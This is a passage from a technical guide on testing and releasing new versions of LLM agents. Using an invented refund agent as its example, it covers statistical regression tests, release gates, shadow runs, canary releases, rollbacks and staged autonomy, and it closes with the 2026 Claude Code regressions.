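The estimate is unstable when *k* is close to *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026) takes an agent with 8 successes in 10 trials, calculates a pass^8 of 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. For an agent with a true success rate of 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. With ten trials, the formula can only return 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so one more success would have raised the estimate from 2.2% to 20%.

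### Why a perfect score is the wrong requirement

Suppose each of the shop's 100 regression tasks succeeds 99% of the time. If the suite runs each task once, all 100 will pass 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A release gate (the rule that decides whether a version can be released) that requires a perfect score would therefore block this agent 63% of the time, even if nobody had changed it. With five trials per task, the agent would get a perfect score less than 1% of the time.

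Engineers who face such a gate are likely to rerun the suite until it passes, which defeats the gate's purpose. A worse version that succeeds 97% of the time on each task has a 5% chance of a perfect score in one run, but a 39% chance of at least one perfect score in ten runs.

### What 18 successes in 20 trials show

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For success rates, the Wilson interval works well even with few trials. Its two ends are

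[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p̂* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of trials and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 18 successes in 20 trials, *p̂* is 0.90 and the calculation becomes (0.996 ± 0.163) / 1.192. The interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the agent may fail one request in thirty or nearly one in three.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives 77% to 103% for the same data. For 20 successes in 20 trials, it gives 100% to 100%, which implies that the agent can never fail. The Wilson interval for those 20 trials is 84% to 100%.

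### How many trials to plan

The shop should choose the number of trials before running them, based on the smallest drop that would change its decision. It also has to choose a false-alarm rate, which is the probability of reporting a regression when there is none, and the power, which is the probability of detecting a drop of that size when it exists.

Take a fall from 90% to 80%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 90%. If the shop knows the old rate exactly, it needs about 100 trials of the new version. Usually it has to estimate both rates, and the uncertainty in the old one adds to the uncertainty in the new one. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a technical report on regression testing for agents, uses this formula for the number of trials per version:

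*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The values 1.645 and 1.282 correspond to the two error rates, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new success rates. For a drop from 90% to 80%, the result is about 215 trials per version, or 430 in total. Other drops need very different numbers of trials.

| Old rate | New rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 19 |
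| 90% | 80% | 215 |
| 99% | 95% | 308 |
| 97% | 93% | 505 |
| 90% | 85% | 746 |

Detecting a drop of five percentage points takes more than three times as many runs as detecting a drop of ten. A fall from 97 to 93 passes out of 100 is weak evidence that the new version is worse. If both versions were equally good and produced ten failures between them, the new version would have seven or more of those failures about one time in six.

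Small differences on large benchmarks also take a lot of computation to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with the typical variation in their data, a team needs about nine full runs per agent to detect a two-point improvement with 80% power, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. Their 60,000 trials used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 each. At that rate, nine runs of 500 tasks would use about 1.9 billion tokens for each version.

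Grading errors further increase the number of trials needed. If a grader misjudges 5% of successes and 5% of failures, true success rates of 90% and 80% appear as 86% and 77%. Detecting this smaller gap takes about 315 trials per version instead of 215, so improving the grader may save more money than any statistical method.

### Comparing both versions on the same tasks

Running both versions on the same tasks removes much of the variation from differences in task difficulty. Suppose the old version passes 97 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 93. Both pass 92 tasks and both fail 2. Only the old version passes another 5, and only the new version passes the remaining 1.

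Only these last six tasks help show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability that at least five of six favour the old version would be 7/64, or 11%, which is too high to rule out chance. If the split had been five to none, the probability would have been 3%. This is an exact form of McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends for pass-or-fail results on the same tasks.

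With several trials per task, the shop can subtract the success rates task by task and average the differences. For *n* tasks, the variance of that average is

(*s*²ₒₗd + *s*²ₙₑw − 2 Cov) / *n*

where the *s*² terms measure how much each version's success rate varies between tasks and Cov measures how far the two versions find the same tasks hard. For example, if the success rates of both versions have a standard deviation of 25 points across 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.8, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give 7. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a related method, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to compare the number of successes on each task.

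Paired comparisons still need repeated trials. Jarmak describes a comparison in which one configuration of a programming agent led another by 0.054 points on a five-task set. One task with a difference of 0.300 accounted for the entire lead. After three runs of each configuration, the lead shrank to 0.0035, with an interval that included zero. The difference on that task, which a single unusually low score had caused, disappeared.

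The two versions must also receive the same task in the same state. In another of Jarmak's designs, the pairing was invalid because one configuration received a modified copy of the code and the other received the original, even though the tasks had the same names.

Running more trials shows more precisely how an agent performs on the tasks in the suite, but estimating its performance on other requests of the same kind more precisely requires more tasks. *Stateful CARS* (2026) compares agents in 90 paired runs, but the runs use six variants of the same 15 tasks, so the analysis treats them as 15 groups instead of 90 independent results. Two variants of one configuration moved the average reward by 0.133 in opposite directions. The paper concludes that a reliable comparison would need at least ten times as many tasks.

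### False alarms from many tasks

A team that tests each of its 100 tasks separately, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each test, should expect about five false alarms per release and has a 99% chance of at least one.

Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction to limit the probability of any false alarm to 5%. For each task, the test produces a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if the new version were no worse. With 100 tasks, the smallest *p*-value must be below 5%/100 to count as a regression, the next below 5%/99, and so on until one is not below its limit.

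With only a few trials, no result can meet this corrected limit. If each version gets five trials, the worst possible result for a task is that the old version succeeds every time and the new one fails every time. The *p*-value is then 1/252, or 0.4%, which is eight times the limit of 0.05%. A task that goes from always succeeding to always failing counts as a regression only with at least seven trials per version.

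The shop should therefore base its statistical decision on the whole suite or on a few large groups of tasks. Engineers can use the results for single tasks to choose which trajectories to read first. If the new version has failed a task five times because a changed description leads it to call `issue_credit`, engineers can find the cause in the trajectories and fix it without a *p*-value.

Choosing the best of several candidates also produces misleading results. If the shop tests five prompts and picks the highest scorer, luck has probably raised that prompt's score. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), researchers guarded against this by screening variants of a programming agent on 48 tasks, then testing the leader on new tasks with a pass rule and analysis script they had fixed in advance. The leaders of the first two screens lost their advantage on the new tasks.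 The researchers called such results "not confirmed" rather than concluding that the changes had no effect, because their third test had only about an even chance of detecting a gain of the required size.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A test that can only pass or fail a version has to do one or the other even when the evidence is weak. Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". If the shop requires a success rate of at least 85%, a version passes when its whole confidence interval is at or above 85%, fails when the whole interval is below 85%, and is inconclusive otherwise. A version with an observed rate of 90% can therefore pass or be inconclusive, depending on the number of trials.

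| Successes | 95% Wilson interval | Verdict for a required rate of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% | Inconclusive |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

Bhardwaj's rule for comparing two versions is less convincing. It fails a version only if the observed drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum, such as ten points. If the minimum and the true drop are both ten points, the observed drop will be smaller than ten about half of the time. The rule therefore detects such a regression in at most about half of all tests, even with 215 trials per version, although Bhardwaj's theorem gives a detection rate of 90%.

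A non-inferiority test avoids this problem. The shop chooses the largest loss it would accept, say four points, and calculates a confidence interval for the difference between the versions. An interval from −3 to +2 points passes, because it rules out a loss of more than four. An interval from −9 to −1 fails, because the new version is worse and the loss may be too large. An interval from −7 to +3 is inconclusive.

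A non-inferiority test also reverses the burden of proof. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no regression until the data show one, so a team that runs fewer trials is less likely to detect a regression and block its release. In a non-inferiority test, too few trials lead to an inconclusive result instead of a pass.

A statistical gate can still let many bad versions through if its limits are lenient. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for systems that answer questions from company documents. The gate estimates the probability that the new version's success rate is more than three points below the old one's. By default, it blocks the release if that probability is at least 80%, sends it to human review if it is between 50% and 80%, and otherwise promotes the version. A version with a 49% probability of such a loss could therefore be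 released. In simulations with a real regression, the gate promoted the worse version in 22–35% of cases, compared with 29–42% for a simple comparison of scores. Despite this improvement, the gate missed too many regressions for a shop to rely on it for payments.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Engineers often want to stop a test early when the result seems clear. Checking an ordinary significance test after every few trials and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms, because each check is another chance for one. With two checks, a 5% false-alarm rate rises to about 8%. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows a check after every trial and keeps the rates of false alarms and missed regressions close to their chosen values.

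Suppose the shop wants to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, again with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 90%. The test keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each result changes the score by the logarithm of its probability at 80% divided by its probability at 90%:

- A failure adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693.
- A success adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118.

The test rejects the new version when the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and passes it when the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25. A version passes after 20 straight successes, which bring the score to −2.36. Five straight failures bring it to 3.47 and lead to rejection, while four bring it only to 2.77. Each failure takes about six successes to offset, so a version with one early failure needs 25 successes to pass instead of 20.

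The average length is about 54 trials whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half the 100 in the fixed test. (Bhardwaj gives 34 for the 80% case, which doesn't match the formula in the same report.) If the true rate is 85%, the score doesn't drift either way, so the test takes nearly 80 trials on average and sometimes far more. The shop therefore needs to set a maximum number of trials and treat the result as inconclusive if the test reaches it without a decision.

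The maximum number of trials shouldn't be too low. Bhardwaj recommends 30 trials for routine checks that look for drops of at least 15 points. The test of 90% against 80% looks for a smaller drop. With a limit of 30 trials, it would clear a version with a true rate of 90% only about a quarter of the time, and most of the other results would be inconclusive. The test also treats the old rate as known, so the stated error rates don't hold if the 90% is an estimate from 20 trials.

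The shop should shuffle the tasks before applying the test to a whole suite. Otherwise, several hard tasks in a row at the start could cause the test to reject a good version.

### What AgentAssay measured

Bhardwaj published *AgentAssay* in March 2026 with experiments on five models in three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and programming. They comprised 7,605 trials and cost $227. One part compared five ways of checking for regressions, using four of the models. The main results were these:

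| Method | Average trials per check | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials, pass or fail | 100 | 0% |
| Sequential test, pass or fail | 22 | 0% |
| Sequential test with behavioural fingerprints | 20.3 | 86% |
| All methods, including recorded runs | 0 | 94% |

The sequential test used 78% fewer trials than the fixed test. This reduction is close to the best case, because every trial in the comparison passed and the sequential test always stopped after 22 trials. For an agent whose true success rate is 90%, the sequential test would use roughly half as many trials as the fixed test, according to the calculation for the 90%-against-80% test.

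A behavioural fingerprint is a list of numbers that describes how a run proceeded. It includes how often the agent used each tool, the number of steps, the length of the reply, errors and recoveries, and the cost. AgentAssay uses 14 numbers and compares the average fingerprints of two versions with a statistical test, Hotelling's *T*². A fingerprint captures much more information about each run than a single pass or fail. If a new refund agent starts reading the policy three times per request, its fingerprint changes even though the agent still refunds the right amount.

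The contrast between 86% and 0% is weak evidence about finding regressions. Pass/fail testing detected nothing because the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout. Bhardwaj had not deliberately introduced any regressions, but planned to in later experiments. The 86% measures sensitivity to differences in behaviour, and the figure is 79% in other parts of the report.

An agent's behaviour can change without its quality falling. An agent that uses a new tool to fetch the order and the policy together makes fewer calls and has a different fingerprint, but it may be better. An agent that refunds the wrong order, 4471 instead of 4417, may have almost the same fingerprint as before, because it can use the same tools in the same number of steps and write a reply of the same length, and AgentAssay's fingerprint doesn't include the order number. Changed fingerprints are therefore a good reason to read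 some trajectories, especially when the pass rate is too close to 100% to reveal much, but they should not block a release on their own.

A more basic problem is that the figure of zero trials comes from analysing recorded runs. These can show whether the version that produced them broke a rule or left some tools unused but, as with replay, not what a new version would do differently. Detecting a regression generally requires runs of the new version, according to Bhardwaj's own theorem. Stored results can replace new trials of the old version, which halves the number of new trials needed, as long as the test conditions have not changed.

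### Paying for repeated trials

The cost of testing depends mainly on the price of one run. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent costs $5 to $15 per run, so 100 trials of each of 50 tasks would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In the AgentAssay experiments, where the runs were short, 100 trials cost an average of 29 cents.

The refund agent lies between these extremes. At an assumed 5 cents per trial, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% on every task separately would take 43,000 trials and cost $2,150. Running each task five times with each version would take 1,000 trials and cost $50. This could detect a fall from 97% to 93% across the whole suite, but not on a single task.

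Sources disagree about whether to save money by testing on a cheaper model. Bhardwaj suggests running most trials on a smaller model whose behaviour correlates with that of the real one. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing company agents, rules out weaker substitutes because models differ in how well they follow instructions. It instead limits routine tests to 5–15% of the cases, including every safety case, all cases for the behaviour under change, earlier regressions and a sample of ordinary requests. Running fewer cases on the real model is safer for a release decision, since a new tool description may confuse one model and not another. A cheaper model is still useful for finding prompts that would fail on any model.

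### Setting the release gate

A release gate needs separate limits for errors of different severity. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* assigns each run to one of five classes, from most to least severe: forbidden actions, incorrect conclusions, unnecessary refusals or handovers, justified refusals or handovers, and correct results. It allows no forbidden actions. It also limits unnecessary handovers, so an agent can't pass by sending every difficult request to a person.

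The refund agent's gate could use the following rules. The limits are invented, and the shop would have to choose its own.

| What the gate checks | Requirement | If the version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to the wrong customer, above the price or without an identity check | None in any trial | Block |
| Correct final outcome | The interval rules out a loss of more than 4 points | Block, or follow the rule for inconclusive results |
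| Unnecessary handovers to staff | At most 3 points more than before | Human review |
| Tone and wording | At most 10 points worse than before | Release and fix later |
| Cost per successful request | At most 15% higher | Human review |
| Response time | 95% of requests take under 20 seconds | Human review |

The rule on forbidden payments applies even if the new version is no worse than the old one. One payment to the wrong customer shows that the system allows it, and the shop should fix that. This strict rule is practical only if the harness enforces it, because tests can miss rare failures. An agent that makes a forbidden payment in one trial out of a thousand would still pass a 500-trial gate 61% of the time. Requests that the harness refuses should have a separate limit, since they show that the model is getting worse before any money is lost.

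The cost limit should apply to the cost per successful request, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calculates by dividing the total cost, including failed attempts, recovery and human review, by the number of successes. Suppose the old version costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time, while the new one costs 8 cents and succeeds 80% of the time. If it costs $4 for staff to correct each failure, the cost per success rises from 32 cents to $1.10.

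The comparison also needs a rule for missing results. In the gate that Zeloni and colleagues describe, a case goes to human review if the model grader returns a malformed verdict and is "not evaluable" if it has no measurements, and neither outcome counts as a pass. Treating missing verdicts as zeros would make a broken grader look like a bad agent, and leaving them out could hide the runs in which the agent crashed.

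The shop should decide how to handle inconclusive results before it sees any. *Operon-S1* (2026), a study of biomedical agents, gives borderline configurations a second round of trials and judges both rounds together. This is better than discarding a disappointing first round, but the shop should fix the number of rounds in advance and account for the extra check when setting its error rates. If the result is still inconclusive, Bhardwaj's gate passes the decision to a person.

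That person has to weigh the consequences of waiting. If the change is an optional edit to the prompt, the shop can keep the old version until it has better evidence. If the provider is about to retire the model, the shop can't keep the old version and may have to release the replacement with a lower refund limit or more human approvals.

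## Releasing a new version in stages

A new version can pass its pre-release tests and still fail in front of customers. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey by the news site VentureBeat. Of the respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% had seen this happen with an agent or language-model feature within the past year.

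The best-known form of staged release is the canary release, which sends a small share of real traffic to the new version first. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, releases each of its own code changes this way and automatically halts the rollout if measurements indicate a problem. Canary releases are familiar from conventional software, but agents complicate them because they change outside systems and remember earlier sessions.

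### Five stages for the refund agent

Suppose the shop receives 2,000 refund requests a day and wants to move its agent to a new model. A cautious plan could look like this (all numbers are invented).

| Stage | Entry condition | What the shop measures | Duration | What stops the release or brings back the old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use, on test orders | The version passes the release gate | Wrong tool calls, confusing replies, crashes | 3 days | A forbidden action, or a serious fault that staff can repeat |
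| Shadow run, on copies of all requests | No serious fault is open, and the harness blocks every write | Proposed refunds that differ from the old version's, cost, response time | 7 days | A proposed payment that breaks a rule |
| Canary, 5% of customers | A person has judged the differing refunds, and the team has rehearsed a rollback | The refund table, handovers to staff, repeat contacts, complaints, a graded sample of sessions | 24 days | One forbidden payment, or clear evidence of a success rate more than 4 points lower |
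| Wider shares, 25% and then 50% | Complaints about the first 1,000 canary sessions have had two weeks to arrive | The same, plus load on the tools and total refunds per day | 7 days each | The same, or refund totals well above the forecast |
| Full release | No unexplained difference remains at 50% | The same, compared with the old version's last weeks | The old version stays ready for 30 days | The same |

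Teams often release a new version to employees first. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of developers of deployed agents, reports that teams do this because errors do less harm internally and people are on hand to correct them. This stage finds crashes and awkward replies, but it gives no estimate of the success rate with customers, because employees know the refund policy and describe problems clearly.

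Besides limiting the number of users, a team can limit which users, tools and systems a rollout includes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests starting with trained or experienced users, allowing only vetted tools, or connecting the agent only to lower-risk systems. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

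GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, used all three limits when it introduced programming agents in October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use them, and only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and without outside tool servers. Meanwhile, the agency built central logging and a way to connect agents to approved servers from a sandbox. The second phase extends access to developers in other agencies and then to contractors, and adds tool servers one at a time. GovTech also removed some approval requests after the first phase because the constant prompts were tiring the people who had to answer them.

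The refund agent's plan takes almost seven weeks, which many teams would find too slow. Akuity's *How to Deliver AI Agents with NVIDIA OpenShell and Kargo* cites a 2025 survey in which 70% of respondents updated their prompts at least monthly and more than half updated their models that often. Such teams need a shorter process for small changes. IMDA suggests a light review for prompt refinements and a full one for new models or more autonomy. But the line that harmed Claude Code was a small prompt change, so the type of change doesn't reliably indicate its risk. The shop should instead choose the process based on what the change could affect. An edit to the rules on when to pay refunds should go through the full plan, while a new greeting can go through a canary of a few days.

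### Releasing the version that was tested

All of this assumes that customers receive the version that passed the tests. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (2026) explains that Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for hosting agents, sends requests to the latest version by default, so a team that uploads a candidate for testing may release it by accident. Microsoft advises teams to pin the version that serves users before they create the candidate, record the candidate's exact version once, and promote that version without looking up "latest" again. Teams often missed this requirement in the rollouts behind the article, whereas splitting traffic between versions was something they could leave until later.

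Snowflake has a similar pitfall. Its *Cortex Agent versioning* explains that while an agent has only one committed version, requests that don't specify a version go to the working copy, so users see a developer's edits immediately, before the developer commits them.

Ordinary health checks do not catch this kind of mix-up. El Bruno (2026), in *The deployment succeeded, but I deployed the wrong agent*, describes a deployment that produced no errors. When El Bruno asked the agent who it was, it answered that it was ChatGPT, although the source code instructed it to introduce itself as a sample agent written in C#. El Bruno had deployed from the wrong revision of the code, but first suspected an outdated cache. To guard against this, the shop can have the harness log a hash of the release manifest in every session. The release software then compares that hash with the tested version's before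 any customer arrives.

A team with servers in several regions has to repeat the canary check in each one. Microsoft treats every region as a separate release because the available models, tools and settings can differ, so a canary in Europe is weak evidence of how the new version will behave on American servers.

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the new version works on copies of real requests while the old version serves the customers. AWS recommends such runs because real traffic exposes problems that a staging environment can't reproduce. If the software only reads and replies, the team can compare the two versions' outputs and discard the new ones. The refund agent also pays people, so the harness has to block every call that would change something, including calls that send emails or write to the agent's memory.

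After the first withheld call, the run no longer matches real conditions. Suppose the new version requests a $38 refund for order 4417. The harness can end the run there, or it can return a made-up "accepted" response and let the agent continue. If the agent then looks up the order again, the live order service will show whatever the old version did. The agent's history may then contradict the real state of the order, and Pakhomov and colleagues found that agents complete fewer tasks under that condition. A simulated ledger removes the contradiction, but faults after that point may come from the simulator. The useful part of the run also ends if the agent asks the customer a question, as it does in a replay.

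Changes the old version has already made to an order can also mislead the new version before its first write, so the harness should show the new version each order as it stood when the customer's message arrived.

With that precaution, the shop can compare the two versions fairly up to the first write, which for this agent is usually the refund. Suppose that over a week they propose the same action, order and amount for 13,300 of 14,000 requests. The shop can ignore the matches at first, although agreement is only weak evidence that either version is right. It can have someone judge a random sample of the 700 differences without knowing which version proposed which refund.

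Shadow runs roughly double the cost of model calls and put extra load on the order service. They also send customers' data through a second system, which may matter if the new version uses a different model provider.

### Canaries and live comparisons

A canary is most informative when it is run as a live A/B comparison, in which the shop randomly assigns customers to the old or new version and compares the results over the same days. If the shop instead compared this week's canary with last week's average, it would confuse the effects of the new version with those of a sale, a courier strike or a slow payment service.

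The shop should assign each customer, rather than each session, to a version, for instance by a hash of the customer number. Otherwise, if one version refuses a customer a refund, the customer could write again and get it from the other. Random assignment conflicts with IMDA's suggestion to start with experienced users, who are less likely to come to harm but also less typical. The shop could start with volunteers to find obvious faults, then use a random 5% of customers to measure the success rate.

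InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that Datadog now lets teams compare agent versions on production traffic instead of relying only on prepared test sets. According to Datadog, teams launch these online experiments with feature flags, which turn a version on for chosen users, and can measure cost, token use and custom evaluation scores.

Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no set of tasks with expected outputs and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. That is understandable where every client needs a different agent, but it leaves customers to find the faults. A payments team should use the live comparison to supplement its regression suite.

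Live sessions also lack a written record of the correct outcome. A program can still check that each refund went to the right customer, did not exceed the price and fell inside the refund window, but it can't easily tell whether the agent wrongly refused someone. To detect wrongful refusals, the shop needs indirect signs, such as repeat contacts, and a random sample of sessions from each version, which staff grade without knowing which version handled them.

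If the shop did know the result of every session, it could calculate how long the canary should run. At 5% of traffic, the canary gets 100 sessions a day. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 90%, the shop would need about 360 canary sessions, or four days, to detect a fall in the success rate from 97% to 93%. This is fewer than the 505 trials per version in an evenly split test, because the other 95% of traffic provides a precise estimate of the old version's success rate. Detecting a fall from 97% to 96% would take about 3,400 canary sessions, or 34 days.

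Some errors cause harm that appears only later. A customer who receives too little money may not notice until the next bank statement. In one of the cases that Pan and colleagues studied, an agent handled insurance approvals, and its developers learned of errors only through financial losses or delays for patients. A two-day canary release in such a business would show no problems even if the agent were making errors.

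The refund agent's canary therefore runs for 24 days, ten to collect 1,000 sessions and 14 for complaints about them to arrive. The shop also has to compare sessions of the same age from the old and new versions. If it counted all of this week's complaints, the old version would look worse, because its total would include complaints about sessions from before the canary began.

A conversation should stay on the agent version that started it, even if the rollout expands before it ends. For example, an email conversation about a refund can last a week, and the shop might raise the new version's share of traffic from 5% to 25% during that time. If the conversation switched to the new version, that version would receive a history of calls written for the old tools, and Xu and colleagues found that agents tend to copy outdated field names from earlier calls. Both versions and their tools must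 therefore run side by side until the last conversation on the old version ends.

The new version can also affect customers of the old one. If it hands twice as many customers to staff, customers of the old version wait longer too, and the comparison understates the difference between the versions. These effects may show up in total queue length and refunds per day when the new version's share rises to 25%, though by then the shop can compare those figures only with earlier weeks.

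### Failures too rare for a canary

If a fault occurs in each session independently with probability *p*, a canary of *n* sessions misses it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A canary of 1,000 sessions therefore misses a fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰).

The same formula limits what a clean result can mean. After *n* sessions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

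(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If a canary of 1,000 sessions has no failures, the agent's failure rate is at most about 0.3% of sessions, with 95% confidence.

| Sessions without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 fault | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 fault |
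|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Below 0.01% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Practically zero | 5% |

At 100 sessions a day, reaching 30,000 sessions would take 300 days. The whole plan, including the weeks at 25% and 50%, covers only 12,900 sessions before full release, which leaves a 28% chance of missing the 1-in-10,000 fault. After full release, that fault would occur every five days on average.

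The bound also assumes that the shop would notice every failure. If its checks detect only half of all wrong payments, a canary of 1,000 sessions with no detected failures bounds the true rate at 0.6% instead of 0.3%. The bound also requires future requests to resemble those in the canary, and a canary run in September contains no Christmas returns. Dishonest customers are a bigger problem, because once somebody posts a way to get undeserved refunds, a request that used to arrive once in 10,000 sessions may arrive every hour.

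A canary can show that the new version is not much worse at common requests, judged by outcomes the shop can check before it decides. It can also reveal crashes, rising costs and conflicts with live systems, often within hours. It can't rule out rare faults, even if the shop extends it as far as is practical.

### What a rollback restores

A rollback returns users to the previous version. It should take minutes, so the shop keeps the old version running and changes a single setting to send new sessions to it. This works only while the provider still offers the old model. The rollback must also restore the old permissions, as Akuity points out in presenting a system that releases an agent's code, configuration and permissions together. If the new version could issue store credit and the rollback restores only the old prompt and model, the old version can issue store credit too, although nobody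 tested it with that permission.

Changes to settings need the same precautions as changes to code. In a software blog post, *The Rollback Is the Product*, paddo (2026) says that configuration, data and automation triggered the worst outages of the past year. Raising the refund limit from $100 to $1,000 takes only one edit, but it still needs a canary release and a tested rollback.

Rolling back a new version prevents further overpayments but does not recover money already paid. Suppose the new version overpays 2% of customers by $40 each, and the shop notices after 1,000 sessions. By then, 20 customers have received a total of $800 too much. The shop can at least list the affected customers quickly, because every session log contains the version. It also has to check any refunds the new version requested that are still waiting for approval, since these would otherwise go out after the rollback.

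After a rollback, the old version may misread memory that the new version wrote. Suppose the new version records refunds in cents and the old one reads them as dollars. The old version would then read a $38 refund as $3,800 and send the customer's next harmless request to the fraud team. Deleting everything the new version wrote would remove the error but also lose real information, such as a promise to call the customer back.

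A safer design labels each memory entry with its version and format, and keeps using the old format until the old version is retired. The shop can test this before the canary by letting the new version handle some test sessions, then running the regression suite on the old version with the resulting memory loaded.

The team must also decide what happens to conversations in progress. The new version can finish them if its only fault is clumsy replies, but if it pays the wrong people, staff should take over, because the old version would have to work from the same confusing conversation history.

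### Autonomy in stages

A rollout can be staged by how much the agent may do without a person, as well as by the number of customers. Restricting what the agent may do alone limits damage from faults that no canary would find. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to auditing actions afterwards. The refund agent could move through similar levels.

| Level | What the refund agent does | Evidence for moving up |
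|---|---|---|
| Read only | Looks up orders and explains the policy, with no access to `issue_refund` | Staff find few errors in a sample of answers |
| Propose | Drafts a refund that an employee enters by hand | Employees rarely change the order or amount |
| Act with approval | Calls `issue_refund`, and the harness waits for an employee to confirm | Employees rarely reject a refund, and they notice wrong ones |
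| Act alone within limits | Pays up to $20, later up to $100 | Audits of the refund table find almost no errors |

Approval rates are good evidence only if the employees check each proposal. People who confirm hundreds of correct refunds tend to stop reading them, a problem known as automation bias. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override the agent and how fast they respond. The shop could also add a few deliberately wrong proposals that the harness will never pay. If employees catch 60% of these and reject 12 of 1,000 real proposals, about 20 of the real proposals were probably wrong.

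With a spending limit, the 3/*n* bound also limits the expected loss in dollars. Suppose 1,000 sessions produce no wrong payment and the harness allows one refund per session. With a $100 limit, the average loss is at most about 30 cents per session (0.3% of $100), or $600 a day at full traffic. A $20 limit reduces the daily figure to $120. A new version can therefore start its canary with the lower limit. The shop should then raise the limit and the share of customers in separate steps, so it can tell which change caused a problem.

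Most teams seem to supervise their agents closely. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. Of the 306 practitioners who responded to their survey, 86 had an agent in production or in a pilot. Only 60 of those 86 answered the question about steps, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 56% to 79% around the 68% figure. The website of ICML, the machine learning conference that accepted the study for 2026, has two abstracts for it, one that gives the sample as 306 practitioners (*Characterizing Agents in Production*) and another that gives it as 86 deployed systems.

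Many respondents also came from the researchers' own professional networks, and the data date from 2025, so today's share may be quite different. The number of steps is also a poor measure of risk. The kettle refund takes three tool calls, so an agent that pays it without asking anyone would still count among the tightly supervised 68%. The restrictions that teams described in interviews are more informative. One agent investigates faults in computer systems but can only write reports for engineers, and another suggests repairs that engineers carry out themselves.

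VentureBeat surveyed organisations about letting changes go live on automated checks alone. Among those that deploy autonomous agents, the share that already allowed this for some changes or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August (32% already allowed it and 24% were working towards it). The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

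The size of this fall is doubtful, though Plumb calls it a meaningful shift among the organisations surveyed. The two surveys reached separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, and the August survey had only 140 respondents. More of the August group had the final say on AI purchases (53% against 44%), but this doesn't explain the fall, which was even larger among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. Still, companies rarely reverse a release policy within a month, so other differences between the groups probably account for part of the fall. The August figures are more useful on their own, and show that opinion is divided.

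The shop can also reduce the agent's autonomy instead of rolling back. If the canary shows an unexplained rise in refunds, the shop can within minutes start requiring approval for every payment, and keep the new version running while engineers investigate.

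## Finding regressions after release

Some regressions pass every test and reach all users. Three such regressions affected Claude Code in March and April 2026, and the account Anthropic published on 23 April is detailed enough to work out what might have caught each one.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The first change deliberately traded some quality for speed. Claude Code has a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed to freeze, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Its tests had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic judged the loss of quality acceptable, but many users disagreed. Anthropic added notices explaining how to raise the setting, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company restored the old default.

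The open question was how much quality users would give up for speed, so more test tasks would not have helped. A live comparison of the two defaults could have answered that question if it had measured both how long users waited and how often they had to redo the agent's work.

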